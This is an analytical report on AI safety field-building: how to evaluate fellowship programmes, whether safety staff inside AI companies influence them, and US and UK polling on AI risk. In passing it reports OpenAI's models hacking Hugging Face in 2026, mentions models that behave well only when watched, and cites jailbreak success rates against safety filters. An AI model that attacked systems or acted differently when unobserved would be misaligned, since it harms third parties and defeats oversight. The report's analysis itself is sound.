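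Organisers can also estimate a programme's effect using the career plans participants had before it began. When an introductory alignment course started in 2022, 18 participants worked on AI safety. About two years later, 123 did so roughly full-time, or 37 per cent of everyone on the course. The organisers compared later survey answers with participants' original plans and concluded that 20 of the 123, about 6 per cent of all participants, would not have been working in the field without the course. This was the organisers' own judgement, but it shows how far a placement rate can exceed a programme's effect.

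A comparison group can lower the estimate of a fellowship's effect. Impact Academy ran Future Academy, a fellowship for people who wanted to do good through their careers, not specifically in AI safety. Ninety-two per cent of its fellows said they had changed their careers in ways they thought would increase their impact, but so did 71 per cent of the control group. At most, the 21-point difference was due to the fellowship, and only if the two groups were alike to begin with.

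AI Safety Camp, which organises part-time online projects, commissioned an outside assessment from Holton and Yagudin, *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*. They looked up 101 participants from three camps, so their results did not depend on who answered a survey. They identified those who had done more AI safety research since the camp and judged whether each would have succeeded without it. They thought that 5 to 10 per cent of participants plausibly became researchers. AI Safety Camp reports, as a preliminary result, that it created one new researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 of funding.

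That is far cheaper than the $250,000 in the illustration, but the camp pays for much less than a residential fellowship does, and the cost per researcher does not measure their quality. The assessors also warned that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, who may not have needed it. Both directors of Arb Research, which carried out the assessment, disclosed that they are alumni of the camp. The assessors tentatively concluded that creating researchers this way was slightly better than funding a typical AI safety project, but that this depended heavily on a donor's views about AI safety.

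### The Center for AI Safety's models

The Center for AI Safety has published the most detailed models of field-building. They cover several ways of reaching students, in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, but not programmes like MATS. The paper measures research in "quality-adjusted research years". One such year is a year of full-time work by a machine-learning scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models withstand inputs designed to fool them). Work counts for more if the researcher is more able or the topic more relevant, and for less if it happens later.

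The Center introduces its method with an example. A $200,000 programme takes 10 undergraduates, each with a 2 per cent chance of becoming a research scientist. Those who do will work for 58 years, on relevant research if the programme runs and on irrelevant research if it does not. Each student therefore adds an average of 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 years of relevant research. The 10 students together add 11.6 years for $200,000, or 58 years per $1 million.

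The Center then replaced these simple assumptions with more realistic ones, in stages. The table shows research years per $1 million after each stage.

| Programme | Cost and number of students | Adding the chance of a research career | Adding ability and topic | Adding productivity, people leaving and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, a 10-day course for high-school students | 15 | 39 | 340 | 4.7 |
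| MLSS, a summer course for undergraduates | 190 | 270 | 1,000 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | 520 | 470 | 2,800 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | 560 | 2,600 | 18,000 | 340 |

The final stage cuts the figure for stipends by a factor of more than 50, mainly because most of the research is years away. The Center values research 20 per cent less for each year of delay because early researchers in a small field can influence how it grows. At that rate, work done eight years from now is worth about 17 per cent as much as work done today. Someone who thinks the best safety research will need more advanced models could reasonably value later work more highly.

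The four programmes rank in the same order in the first and last columns, so the ranking looks more reliable than the figures. But it depends on how much one values future research. With a very high discount on future research, the student group comes first because it includes doctoral students who will soon be doing research, and with a very low discount it is joint last. The Center calls its assumptions "first-pass guesses". It did not discuss its assumptions about Atlas with the programme's main organisers, and Atlas had aims besides AI safety that are not included in the model.

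For comparison, the Center estimated that paying a talented scientist to switch to safety research for a year would produce 170 research years per $1 million. It assumed the scientist was ten times as able as average and the topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Smaller values would have made the student programmes look much better relative to this option.

A companion paper, *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023), credits a $5,200 social event at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, with 150 research years, or 29,000 per $1 million. That would make it about 85 times as cost-effective as undergraduate stipends. The estimate depends on a small assumed change in the careers of many guests, which nobody has measured, though cheap events may well be good value.

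Holton tried to compare his assessment of AI Safety Camp with these models. He assumed that each new researcher would contribute 10 quality-adjusted years and cost $30,000, which gives 333 quality-adjusted years per $1 million. He thought this was close to the Center's result for MLSS, but the Center's final figure for MLSS is 19. Its nearest figure is 340, for undergraduate stipends. The 10 years are also generous by the Center's standards. With a 20 per cent annual discount, a career of average research, however long, would be worth at most 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 years. To reach 10, Holton's researchers would have to be at least twice as able as average, or work on topics at least twice as relevant.

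### What rejected applicants could reveal

None of the 17 programmes in Thomas-Walters's audit had published a follow-up of rejected applicants. She argues that they could do this with little work, since they already have applicants' scores and can find their later jobs and publications online. Applicants just below the cut-off are probably much like those just above it, so a large difference in their later careers would suggest that the programme had an effect. Economists call the full version of this method a regression discontinuity design, and researchers have used it to study grants for young scientists and a start-up accelerator.

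It works best when small differences in score are mostly luck. Thomas-Walters cites one senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers. The later changes in those ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points out of 10, and one of the two junior researchers who eventually did best had at first seemed below average. A fraction of a point between two applicants therefore probably means very little.

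MATS's scores are harder to use than they appear, because its main cut-off in summer 2026 only decided which 600 or so applicants could apply to mentors, and most of those did not get a place. Suppose that people just above the cut-off have a 10 per cent chance of a place, those just below it have none, and the first group is 2 percentage points more likely to enter the field. The estimated effect of a place is then 2 divided by 0.1, or 20 points. Dividing by 0.1 would also turn a 1-point error in the career figures into a 10-point error in the estimate. MATS might do better to compare the last person each mentor accepted with the first person that mentor turned down.

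MATS has already studied applicants near the cut-off. Its *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* compares the lowest scorers who advanced normally with people who advanced by other routes. Its purpose was to improve selection, so it covers how mentors ranked these applicants, not their later careers.

Most programmes are too small to learn much from their own data. A simple comparison needs about 80 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 78 and 58 per cent, and about 300 in each group for a 10-point difference. LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 fellows at a time, so several programmes would have to combine their data. They would also need applicants' consent or another legal basis for using the data this way, and Thomas-Walters suggests adding a consent box to future application forms.

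Rejected applicants may also join a similar programme. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a guide updated in September 2026, recommends that organisations direct them to other opportunities. This is kind and probably good for the field, but it complicates comparisons between fellows and rejected applicants. If half of the people whom MATS narrowly rejects go to Astra, comparing them with MATS fellows would measure the benefit of MATS over a mix of Astra and no programme. Researchers would need to record which rejected applicants joined another programme.

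Someone who has run courses for ML4Good, another training programme, objected that near misses are the wrong people to study. In their experience, the best three of 15 participants often achieve more than the other 12 combined, and nobody comparable to them gets rejected. In reply to a similar comment from someone else, Thomas-Walters argued that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. She accepted that her method would help a donor decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but would not settle whether the programme should exist.

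A lottery would provide stronger evidence. One commenter suggested that MATS choose at random among its best applicants for one cohort. Kidd replied that advanced AI might be only a few years away, that mentors are volunteers who insist on choosing their own fellows, and that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. These are good reasons not to assign a mentor a random fellow. They are weaker reasons not to hold a lottery between two applicants whom the mentor rates equally, and they don't apply to looking up people MATS has already rejected.

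Staggered admission would be fairer than a lottery that gives the losers nothing. A programme could accept 40 borderline applicants and choose at random which 20 start in autumn and which in winter. Until the second group starts, any difference between the groups is due to the fellowship or to chance. This would be a good test of whether the fellowship helps people publish or find work sooner, the benefit that Kidd emphasises. It would reveal little about whether the fellowship leads people to found organisations, because both groups would have completed it by the time any were founded.

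According to Kidd, Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but has not published the investigations. He would prefer a capable independent team to do this, but thinks Coefficient Giving may judge such work better than outsiders who do not know the research. Publishing the investigations would let others check whether it does. The audit prompted ML4Good to publish its own assessment, which includes its response rate and full cost per outcome. ML4Good also aims to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

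None of these designs shows whether someone equally good would otherwise have taken the fellow's job. Only employers can answer that. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers who the other finalists were and what they would have done if the person they hired had not applied. The closest example she found comes from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, which reported 15 cases of employers hiring someone they were not otherwise considering.

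## Does working inside AI companies make them safer?

People who work on safety inside AI companies have improved particular safeguards, but there is little sign that they have made any company develop its models more slowly. Supporters of joining these companies argue that they will build powerful systems anyway, so careful people should be involved. Critics answer that safety staff help a dangerous industry recruit, raise money and make better products. Many fellows go on to work at these companies, so a donor who agrees with the critics would value some fellowships much less.

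### Why safety-minded people join

At the end of October 2025, Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), where he had led research into how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it would be. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains that his new job is to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, and the written principles that guide it. The job lets him help write those principles before Anthropic publishes them and outside critics can comment.

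Employees can also study a model during training and test it months before release. METR's embedded evaluators can do some of this at Anthropic without being employed there, but there are only six of them. Most researchers who want to examine an unreleased model still have to work for the company building it.

Anthropic makes a similar case for its own existence, arguing that if it alone stopped, developers with weaker protections would set the pace, according to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026). An individual can likewise argue that someone less careful would otherwise take the job. This argument is stronger at companies with few safety staff. A sixth safety researcher at a company with five might be the only person with time to test for a particular danger, whereas at Anthropic, which has more than a hundred, a colleague might well have done the same work. However,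 a small team also finds it harder to overrule management. Many prominent safety researchers have chosen Anthropic over companies with smaller safety teams.

Some also hope to be present in a crisis, when an employee who sees a dangerous result could warn colleagues, the board or the public. But a company may restrict its most sensitive results to a few senior people as the stakes rise, and the signs of danger may be ambiguous. An employee who goes public too early may lose access before the real emergency. The Hugging Face attack only partly supports this argument, because OpenAI's safety staff helped establish what had happened, but only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion.

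### Do safety staff lend a company credibility?

A respected safety team reassures recruits, investors and regulators even if it has no power to delay a release. Albert Hirschman, who coined the terms "voice" and "exit", described something similar in Lyndon Johnson's government. Officials who doubted the Vietnam War stayed on, and their colleagues came to see dissent as those officials' usual role, which made it safe to discount. This let the doubters feel that they were resisting and their colleagues feel that they had heard the other side.

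Employees and critics can also use the same reputation against the company if it neglects safety, by accusing it of breaking its promise to take safety seriously. The harm is greatest when a team is prominent in public but controls neither its own budget nor release decisions.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

The most public version of the charge, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. It says Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement but is racing to achieve it first, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

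About 80 people had signed the statement when The National reported on it in *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). By the following week, more than 1,000 had signed, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, issue 86 of the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter. The newsletter says the Center led the effort, but the Center's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), says only that it "joined" a coalition.

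The signers hold widely different views. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the legal scholar Laurence Tribe. Max Tegmark and Nate Soares, who want to stop the race to superintelligence, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to advance faster. Some signers have a commercial interest, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI, a competitor of Anthropic.

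The best evidence for the statement comes from Anthropic's own filing for its share sale. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*, the filing described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next and gives the company a potential advantage over competitors. The filing therefore presented self-improvement, which the public was reading about as a danger, as a reason to buy shares.

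The charge about weakened pledges is also largely accurate. Anthropic's 2023 responsible scaling policy committed it to stop training or releasing models above certain levels of risk until it had adequate protections, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. According to Exame, Anthropic now says it would consider a delay if it was in the lead and judged that continuing would materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. It also promised to publish risk reports every three to six months and to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, denied that this was a U-turn. But if Anthropic is behind, or thinks it is, it can now continue where the old policy would have required it to stop.

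The lobbying charge is harder to judge. Anthropic proposed changes to SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not formally support it. A year later Anthropic backed SB 53, which became law. The Center for AI Safety argues that Anthropic supports rules it already meets and resists those that would limit its plans. SB 53 fits that description, though it also gave employees who report dangers new legal protection.

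Anthropic did not immediately reply to The National and does not appear to have publicly answered the statement by early December. It had answered similar criticism earlier in the autumn, after Jacob Coxon's resignation, when a spokesperson said that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The spokesperson cited its tests for dangerous capabilities and its scaling policy, which Anthropic had loosened in February.

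Dario Amodei gave a fuller defence in October, replying to Nathan Calvin of Encode AI. He listed steps that had lost Anthropic money or influence, including strict filtering of biology questions, a delay to its Mythos model, the clash with the Pentagon and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi accepts that these steps hurt the company but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them. Calvin's own list included deals for $500 billion of computing power and a draft bill that would have overridden much state law.

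Some of Anthropic's critics did not sign. The researcher Nathan Lambert found the text too strong. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's executive director, told Gizmodo that some organisations agreed in private but feared losing funding or damaging relationships. The Center's newsletter overstates this point when it calls Anthropic's leadership "roughly" the sole funder of the AI safety field. Most of the field's money in 2025 came from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, through Coefficient Giving. But Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and the company's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, so the claim may become more accurate.

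The share sale went ahead and raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The statement contained no specific request to investors. Nor did it contain a claim that Anthropic is less safe than OpenAI, Google or Meta, which is the comparison that matters most to someone choosing an employer. A researcher could agree with all of it and still think Anthropic was the best frontier company to join.

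### Safety research that improves the product

In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a way to train AI systems on human judgements. People compare pairs of behaviours and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the AI system is trained to behave in ways that this model rates highly. The researchers hoped the method would help train systems to pursue goals that are easy to recognise but hard to define.

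The method also proved commercially valuable. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small language model trained partly in this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. The method can teach a model to refuse a request for a bomb recipe, but it also helped make ChatGPT a success and made chatbots useful enough to start a race between companies.

Safety research that looks unrelated to products may have the same problem. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Hendrycks and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability. A company could therefore report progress on safety when it had only built a stronger model. A researcher who wants to avoid capabilities work might ask whether the product team would have paid for the project anyway. Companies have a commercial reason to fix chatbots that flatter customers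 or invent facts, because customers dislike both. They have less reason to test whether a model behaves well only while someone is watching.

Defenders can reply that companies will adopt a safety method only if it is useful. The harm may also be small if others would soon have found the same method. If a safety researcher discovers a training technique six months before someone else would have, the research brings the resulting capabilities forward by only six months.

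### Pay, loyalty and the loss of independent staff

Share ownership gives staff a personal reason to think well of their employer. An Anthropic employee with $2 million of shares would lose $200,000 if a delayed model cut the share price by a tenth. Friendship and pride in the work may have as strong an effect and are harder to notice. Someone who becomes less worried after joining may have learned that the company is more careful than it looks from outside, or may have got used to the risk.

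The evidence does not suggest that employees stop worrying. More than 500 people at Anthropic signed the July statement on pacing. By September, researchers who had prided themselves on being even-handed were "now sounding terrified", the investor Roy Bahat said in The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). But it is easier for an employee to warn about AI in general than to oppose a release their own team is working on.

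Employers can also influence what staff publish. Daniel Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on research about the risks of advanced AI, and said that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was fit to publish, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*. Carlsmith showed his post about leaving Open Philanthropy to communications staff there and at Anthropic, his new employer, though he stressed that he spoke only for himself. This was a reasonable courtesy, but an independent critic of Anthropic would not need to consider it.

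When someone like Carlsmith joins a company, an independent organisation loses an experienced person. People move in the other direction too. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and by 2024 was head of AI safety at the United States AI Safety Institute, a government body. Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A few years inside a company may make someone a better evaluator or regulator after they leave.

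### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023, under Leike and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to work out how to control systems much more capable than people. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had "secured to date", to be used over four years. Later accounts, including Transformer's, often shortened this to 20 per cent of the company's total computing power, which is a much larger promise. For example, if OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023 and had 500 two years later, the 20 units promised for all four years would have equalled 4 per cent of the later total.

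The team does not seem to have received even the smaller amount, as Leike complained when he resigned. Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never allocated it close to 20 per cent. OpenAI published no figures, and the team had no means of enforcing the promise. Sam Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had "a lot more to do".

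Eight people known for their concern about safety left OpenAI in the roughly three months to 17 May 2024, according to Transformer. William Saunders resigned in February and Ryan Lowe left in March. OpenAI reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April over alleged leaks, and Kokotajlo and the policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe left the same month. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May, and OpenAI closed the Superalignment team that week. Of the ten people credited with substantive work on a Superalignment grants programme announced the previous December, three were still at the company.

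The losses continued over the summer. The Decoder reported Kokotajlo's estimate that about 16 of the roughly 30 people working on the safety of human-level or more capable AI remained. He did not know everyone's reasons, but thought those who left were "individually giving up" rather than acting together. Leike and another senior researcher, John Schulman, went to Anthropic, and Sutskever founded a start-up.

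OpenAI's Superalignment team published useful research in its ten months. In one study, it used a weak model to train a much stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems cleverer than themselves, and found that the strong model often outperformed the weak one. Other researchers could build on that work wherever they were. But Superalignment clearly failed to show that insiders can redirect a company's resources. Its leaders were among the most respected scientists at OpenAI and had a public promise from management, but the company still put products first.

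### A safeguard that employees built

Anthropic's safety researchers had more success with "constitutional classifiers", which screen out requests for help with weapons such as dangerous pathogens. The team writes rules about what the model may and may not discuss. A language model then produces thousands of examples of each, which the team uses to train filters that check users' questions and the model's answers. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that attempts to get round the model's safeguards succeeded 86 per cent of the time without the filters and 4.4 per cent with them. The filters added about 24 per cent to the cost of running the model.

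Anthropic used this method when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make such a weapon. Safety staff had therefore changed what every user could get from the model, and the company accepted that the model would use more computing power and wrongly refuse some questions.

Critics can fairly reply that the filters also helped Anthropic sell a more dangerous model. Its scaling policy at the time required stronger protection before such a release, so the researchers who provided it removed an obstacle to the release. This probably explains why they did better than the Superalignment team. The filters were ready to use in a product the company wanted to launch, whereas the Superalignment team wanted scarce chips for research that might take years to produce results. Insiders seem to have most influence when a safeguard helps the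 company release a product, and least when safety work competes with products for resources.

Sharma resigned in February 2026. In a letter to colleagues, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

### Should worried employees resign?

A resignation can tell the public something and make managers fear losing more people. It also removes a dissenter, whose successor may care less. Leaving does more good than staying if

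P > (a − b) × t

where P is the value of the warning and the pressure it creates, a is the good the employee does inside each year, b is the good a successor would do, and t is the number of years the employee would otherwise have stayed. Suppose a researcher gets two safeguards adopted each year, a successor would manage one, and the researcher would have stayed for three years. Leaving costs three safeguards, or six if the company does not fill the post. If managers reject everything the researcher proposes, leaving costs nothing. Leike was close to that position when he resigned.

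The effect of an employee's public warning depends on what the employee can reveal. Leike described a broken promise that reporters could investigate. Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI the same week Sharma left Anthropic, explained how a specific plan, to put advertising in ChatGPT, might lead to the manipulation of users. Sharma warned that "the world is in peril" but did not say specifically why he was leaving, which gave the public little to act on. David Sacks, a White House adviser, criticised Coxon on similar grounds. According to Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter, Coxon produced no hidden document or incident and, when Wired asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners, replied, "No, not yet." An honest forecast from an insider is still useful, but outsiders can't check it as they can check a broken promise.

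The departures of 2024 had some effect. OpenAI released former staff from their non-disparagement agreements, though reporting on its contracts was the more direct cause, and on 28 May it announced a new safety committee of board members. Kokotajlo later co-signed a letter to California's governor criticising OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, which he could hardly have done as an employee, but the governor vetoed the bill.

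Hirschman warned that the people who care most about an organisation's quality may leave first, taking their complaints with them. In Granovetter's model, each person acts only once enough others have, so one departure can stop a whole group from acting. If only one of 100 employees is willing to be the first to sign a petition, and that employee resigns and nobody equally bold takes the job, the other 99 will not sign, although they have not changed their minds.

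But a resignation can also encourage colleagues to speak. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, observed that Coxon's departure differed from earlier ones because important staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed his warning. OpenAI's safety staff left one after another in 2024, and each departure left fewer people to protest about the next problem.

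Instead of staying silent or resigning, employees can threaten to quit unless the company makes a particular change. Astral Codex Ten suggests discussing this first with the lawyers at Psst. If the threat works, the dissenter stays at the company. The threat is credible only if the company would miss the employee and the employee is willing to leave. It works better from a group, as in November 2023, when most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Sam Altman.

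Safety researchers can also stay at the companies and speak openly. *safety researchers should take public stance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, urges them to publicly support halting the development of superhuman AI. One reply disputes both that a ban is the best plan and that the lack of such statements is what prevents one. Evan Hubinger warned publicly about extinction in September and has kept his job at Anthropic, so companies can tolerate very frank opinions. OpenAI's dismissals in October suggest that contact with outside organisations is riskier.

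Resignation therefore makes most sense for employees who have lost their influence, know something specific that they can lawfully disclose, and have colleagues ready to follow up. They should probably speak to a lawyer before they resign, because the information that would make their departure useful is also what the company is most likely to call confidential. The case for resigning is weakest for someone who still gets safeguards adopted at a company with few other safety staff, and whose departure would tell the public nothing new.

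## Has public opinion moved, and did insiders move it?

Americans were already uneasy about AI before OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. Pollsters who asked the same question before and after those events found little change in general attitudes, although worry about extinction may have grown in some groups. Insiders' warnings reached a very large audience, but no study appears to have measured how many people they persuaded.

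### Changes since 2021

Most polls on AI ask a question once and never repeat it. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data are rare.

Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2023, as ChatGPT became popular, and has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the latest result, 52 per cent of 3,488 adults surveyed on 22–28 June, before the Hugging Face attack. Since 2023, concern has clearly grown only among adults under 30, from 42 to 55 per cent.

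Gallup and Bentley University ask people whether AI does more harm than good. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 40 per cent thought so in 2023, 31 per cent in 2025 and 39 per cent in 2026. The rise since 2025 only returned opinion to about its 2023 level.

YouGov's question, which is closer to the fears of AI safety campaigners, asks how concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 46 per cent of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). The share was 43 per cent of 1,989 adults that November and 36 per cent of 1,110 in late 2024, as reported by MarketingProfs. Sampling error could explain only about 3 points of the 10-point fall since April 2023. In mid-2025, a year before the events of 2026, YouGov (2025) found that concern had risen since March.

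That later rise has been uneven. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61 and 44 per cent by September 2026. One might expect a frightening event or a persuasive warning to move both groups, so the gap suggests that politics matters too, perhaps because President Trump opposes slowing AI down.

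### Before and after July and September 2026

Quinnipiac University's polls offer one of the few direct comparisons of public opinion before and after the events. In March 2026, 55 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Six months later, after the attack and the resignation, the figure was 53 per cent, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On this measure, the rise in negative opinion came before the events and did not continue after them.

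Reuters and Ipsos ask whether AI is having a negative effect on society. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39 per cent of 1,277 adults thought so in a poll that ended on 20 September, up from 36 per cent in August. The August poll came after OpenAI disclosed the attack but before Coxon resigned, so the comparison bears on the September warnings in particular. Each poll has its own sampling error, and the margin for the change between them is

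√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4 points,

if the August poll had the same 3-point margin as September's. A 3-point rise could therefore be chance. The true change might also have been as large as 7 points.

A poll released on 8 October by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, found that 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). AP-NORC reported no earlier result for this question, so the nearest comparison is with YouGov (2026), which found at the end of May that 65 per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly. The figure was 71 per cent on a similar YouGov question earlier that month. The two pollsters' methods differ, but these results do not suggest a jump over the summer.

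Some evidence points the other way. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll from 18–21 September in which 53 per cent of Democrats but only 29 per cent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* came after the week of warnings that included the resignation. Britain also has a precedent from 2023, when the share of Britons naming AI among the most likely causes of human extinction was 10 points higher than in YouGov's previous survey, in February 2022. YouGov (2023) linked the rise to a statement on extinction organised by the Center for AI Safety and signed by senior AI researchers, but ChatGPT had also appeared between the two surveys.

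Support for slowing AI development was high well before insiders asked for it. Three pollsters have asked Americans to choose between careful and fast development:

- In May 2025, 77 per cent wanted companies to get AI right even if that meant slower progress, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025).
- In December 2025, 8 in 10 registered voters preferred a careful approach to rapid development that would keep the country ahead of rivals such as China, as Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported for Fox News.
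- In September 2026, 73 per cent told Reuters/Ipsos that developing AI safely mattered more than staying ahead of the world.

The wording varied, so the small fall at the end means little, but these polls don't suggest that the public became more supportive of caution in 2026. Polls on a pause don't suggest it either. Almost 70 per cent backed a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development in April 2023, according to Reason's *Polls Reveal Americans' Fears About A.I* (2023), and support was still about 60 per cent when YouGov used more neutral wording. In September 2026, 48 per cent told Politico's pollster that AI development should pause, while 31 per cent wanted it to continue.

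More people support slowing AI development than stopping it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, found that very few wanted to stop AI completely, because most thought the United States had to compete with China and expected medical breakthroughs. When Quinnipiac offered the option to stop work on powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated", 30 per cent chose it and 47 per cent preferred to slow down. The July petitioners had asked for the means to pace development rather than for a halt, so they were close to majority opinion, whether or not they had influenced it.

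### Concern and priority

The number of Americans who fear extinction depends heavily on the question asked. The table compares five polls from 2026, including The Argument's (*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026), Politico's (reported in The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity*, 2026), and one for ABC News and The Washington Post (reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

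| Poll | Opinion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | If anyone builds a superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die | 22% |
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June, 3,008 registered voters | AI is likely to cause human extinction | 27% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH, published in October | The growth of AI brings a high risk of human extinction | 33% |
| Politico, in The Blaze, 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
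| Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

Most of the more than threefold difference between the first and last rows probably comes from the wording of the questions rather than from growing fear over the summer. It takes much less conviction to be "somewhat concerned" about something that might happen than to agree that everyone will die.

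Few voters who think extinction from AI is likely treat AI as a top political issue. In The Argument's poll, 27 per cent of voters thought extinction likely, but only 6 per cent put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high, which leaves only about 2 per cent who thought it likely and put AI in their top two. Most of the voters who gave AI priority must therefore have had other reasons.

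AP-NORC's finding that about 8 in 10 adults consider it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control does not contradict this, because respondents rated each goal separately and could call them all important. A similar share wanted the government to protect workers.

Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks opinion could change quickly once people see harm in their own lives. He compares AI to abortion, where polls had not shown how badly the end of Roe v. Wade would hurt Republicans until it happened. By late September, 69 per cent of Reuters/Ipsos respondents had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Without a repeat of The Argument's question after the summer, nobody can tell whether this attention made AI a higher priority for the public.

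### Does it matter who gives the warning?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a warning about AI persuades more people when it comes from a company employee than from an academic, an activist or a politician. YouGov came close in its May–June poll, which adapted five statements about AI from Pope Leo XIV and prominent AI leaders and critics. But it left out their names, so the results measure the appeal of the claims, not the speakers. Fifty-four per cent agreed with Sam Altman's statement that AI will change jobs as earlier technologies did. The statement from the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that superintelligence would kill everyone did far worse.

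Older experiments on other subjects suggest that a message's source affects how persuasive it is. In 1951 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles on four topics and varied the supposed source. One article claimed that an atomic submarine was already feasible. Among the 25 students who thought the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had written it, a net 36 per cent moved towards its conclusion. The net change was zero among the 36 students who thought it came from the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Across all four topics, the average net change was 22.5 per cent for trusted sources and 8.4 per cent for distrusted ones, but the difference had disappeared a month later.

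Speakers also gain credibility by arguing against their own interests. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster and colleagues, a criminal who wanted weaker courts persuaded hardly anyone, but one who wanted stronger courts was about as persuasive as a prosecutor. An AI researcher who asks for slower development has both expert knowledge and something to lose. But 74 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and some of that distrust may extend to their staff, though perhaps less to someone who has just resigned.

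These experiments were small, and neither was about AI. A proper test would show several groups the same warning and change only the speaker's name and job. Detecting a 5-point difference between two speakers would take about 1,600 people in each group, which the organisations that fund AI polling could easily afford.

### From group chats to YouTube

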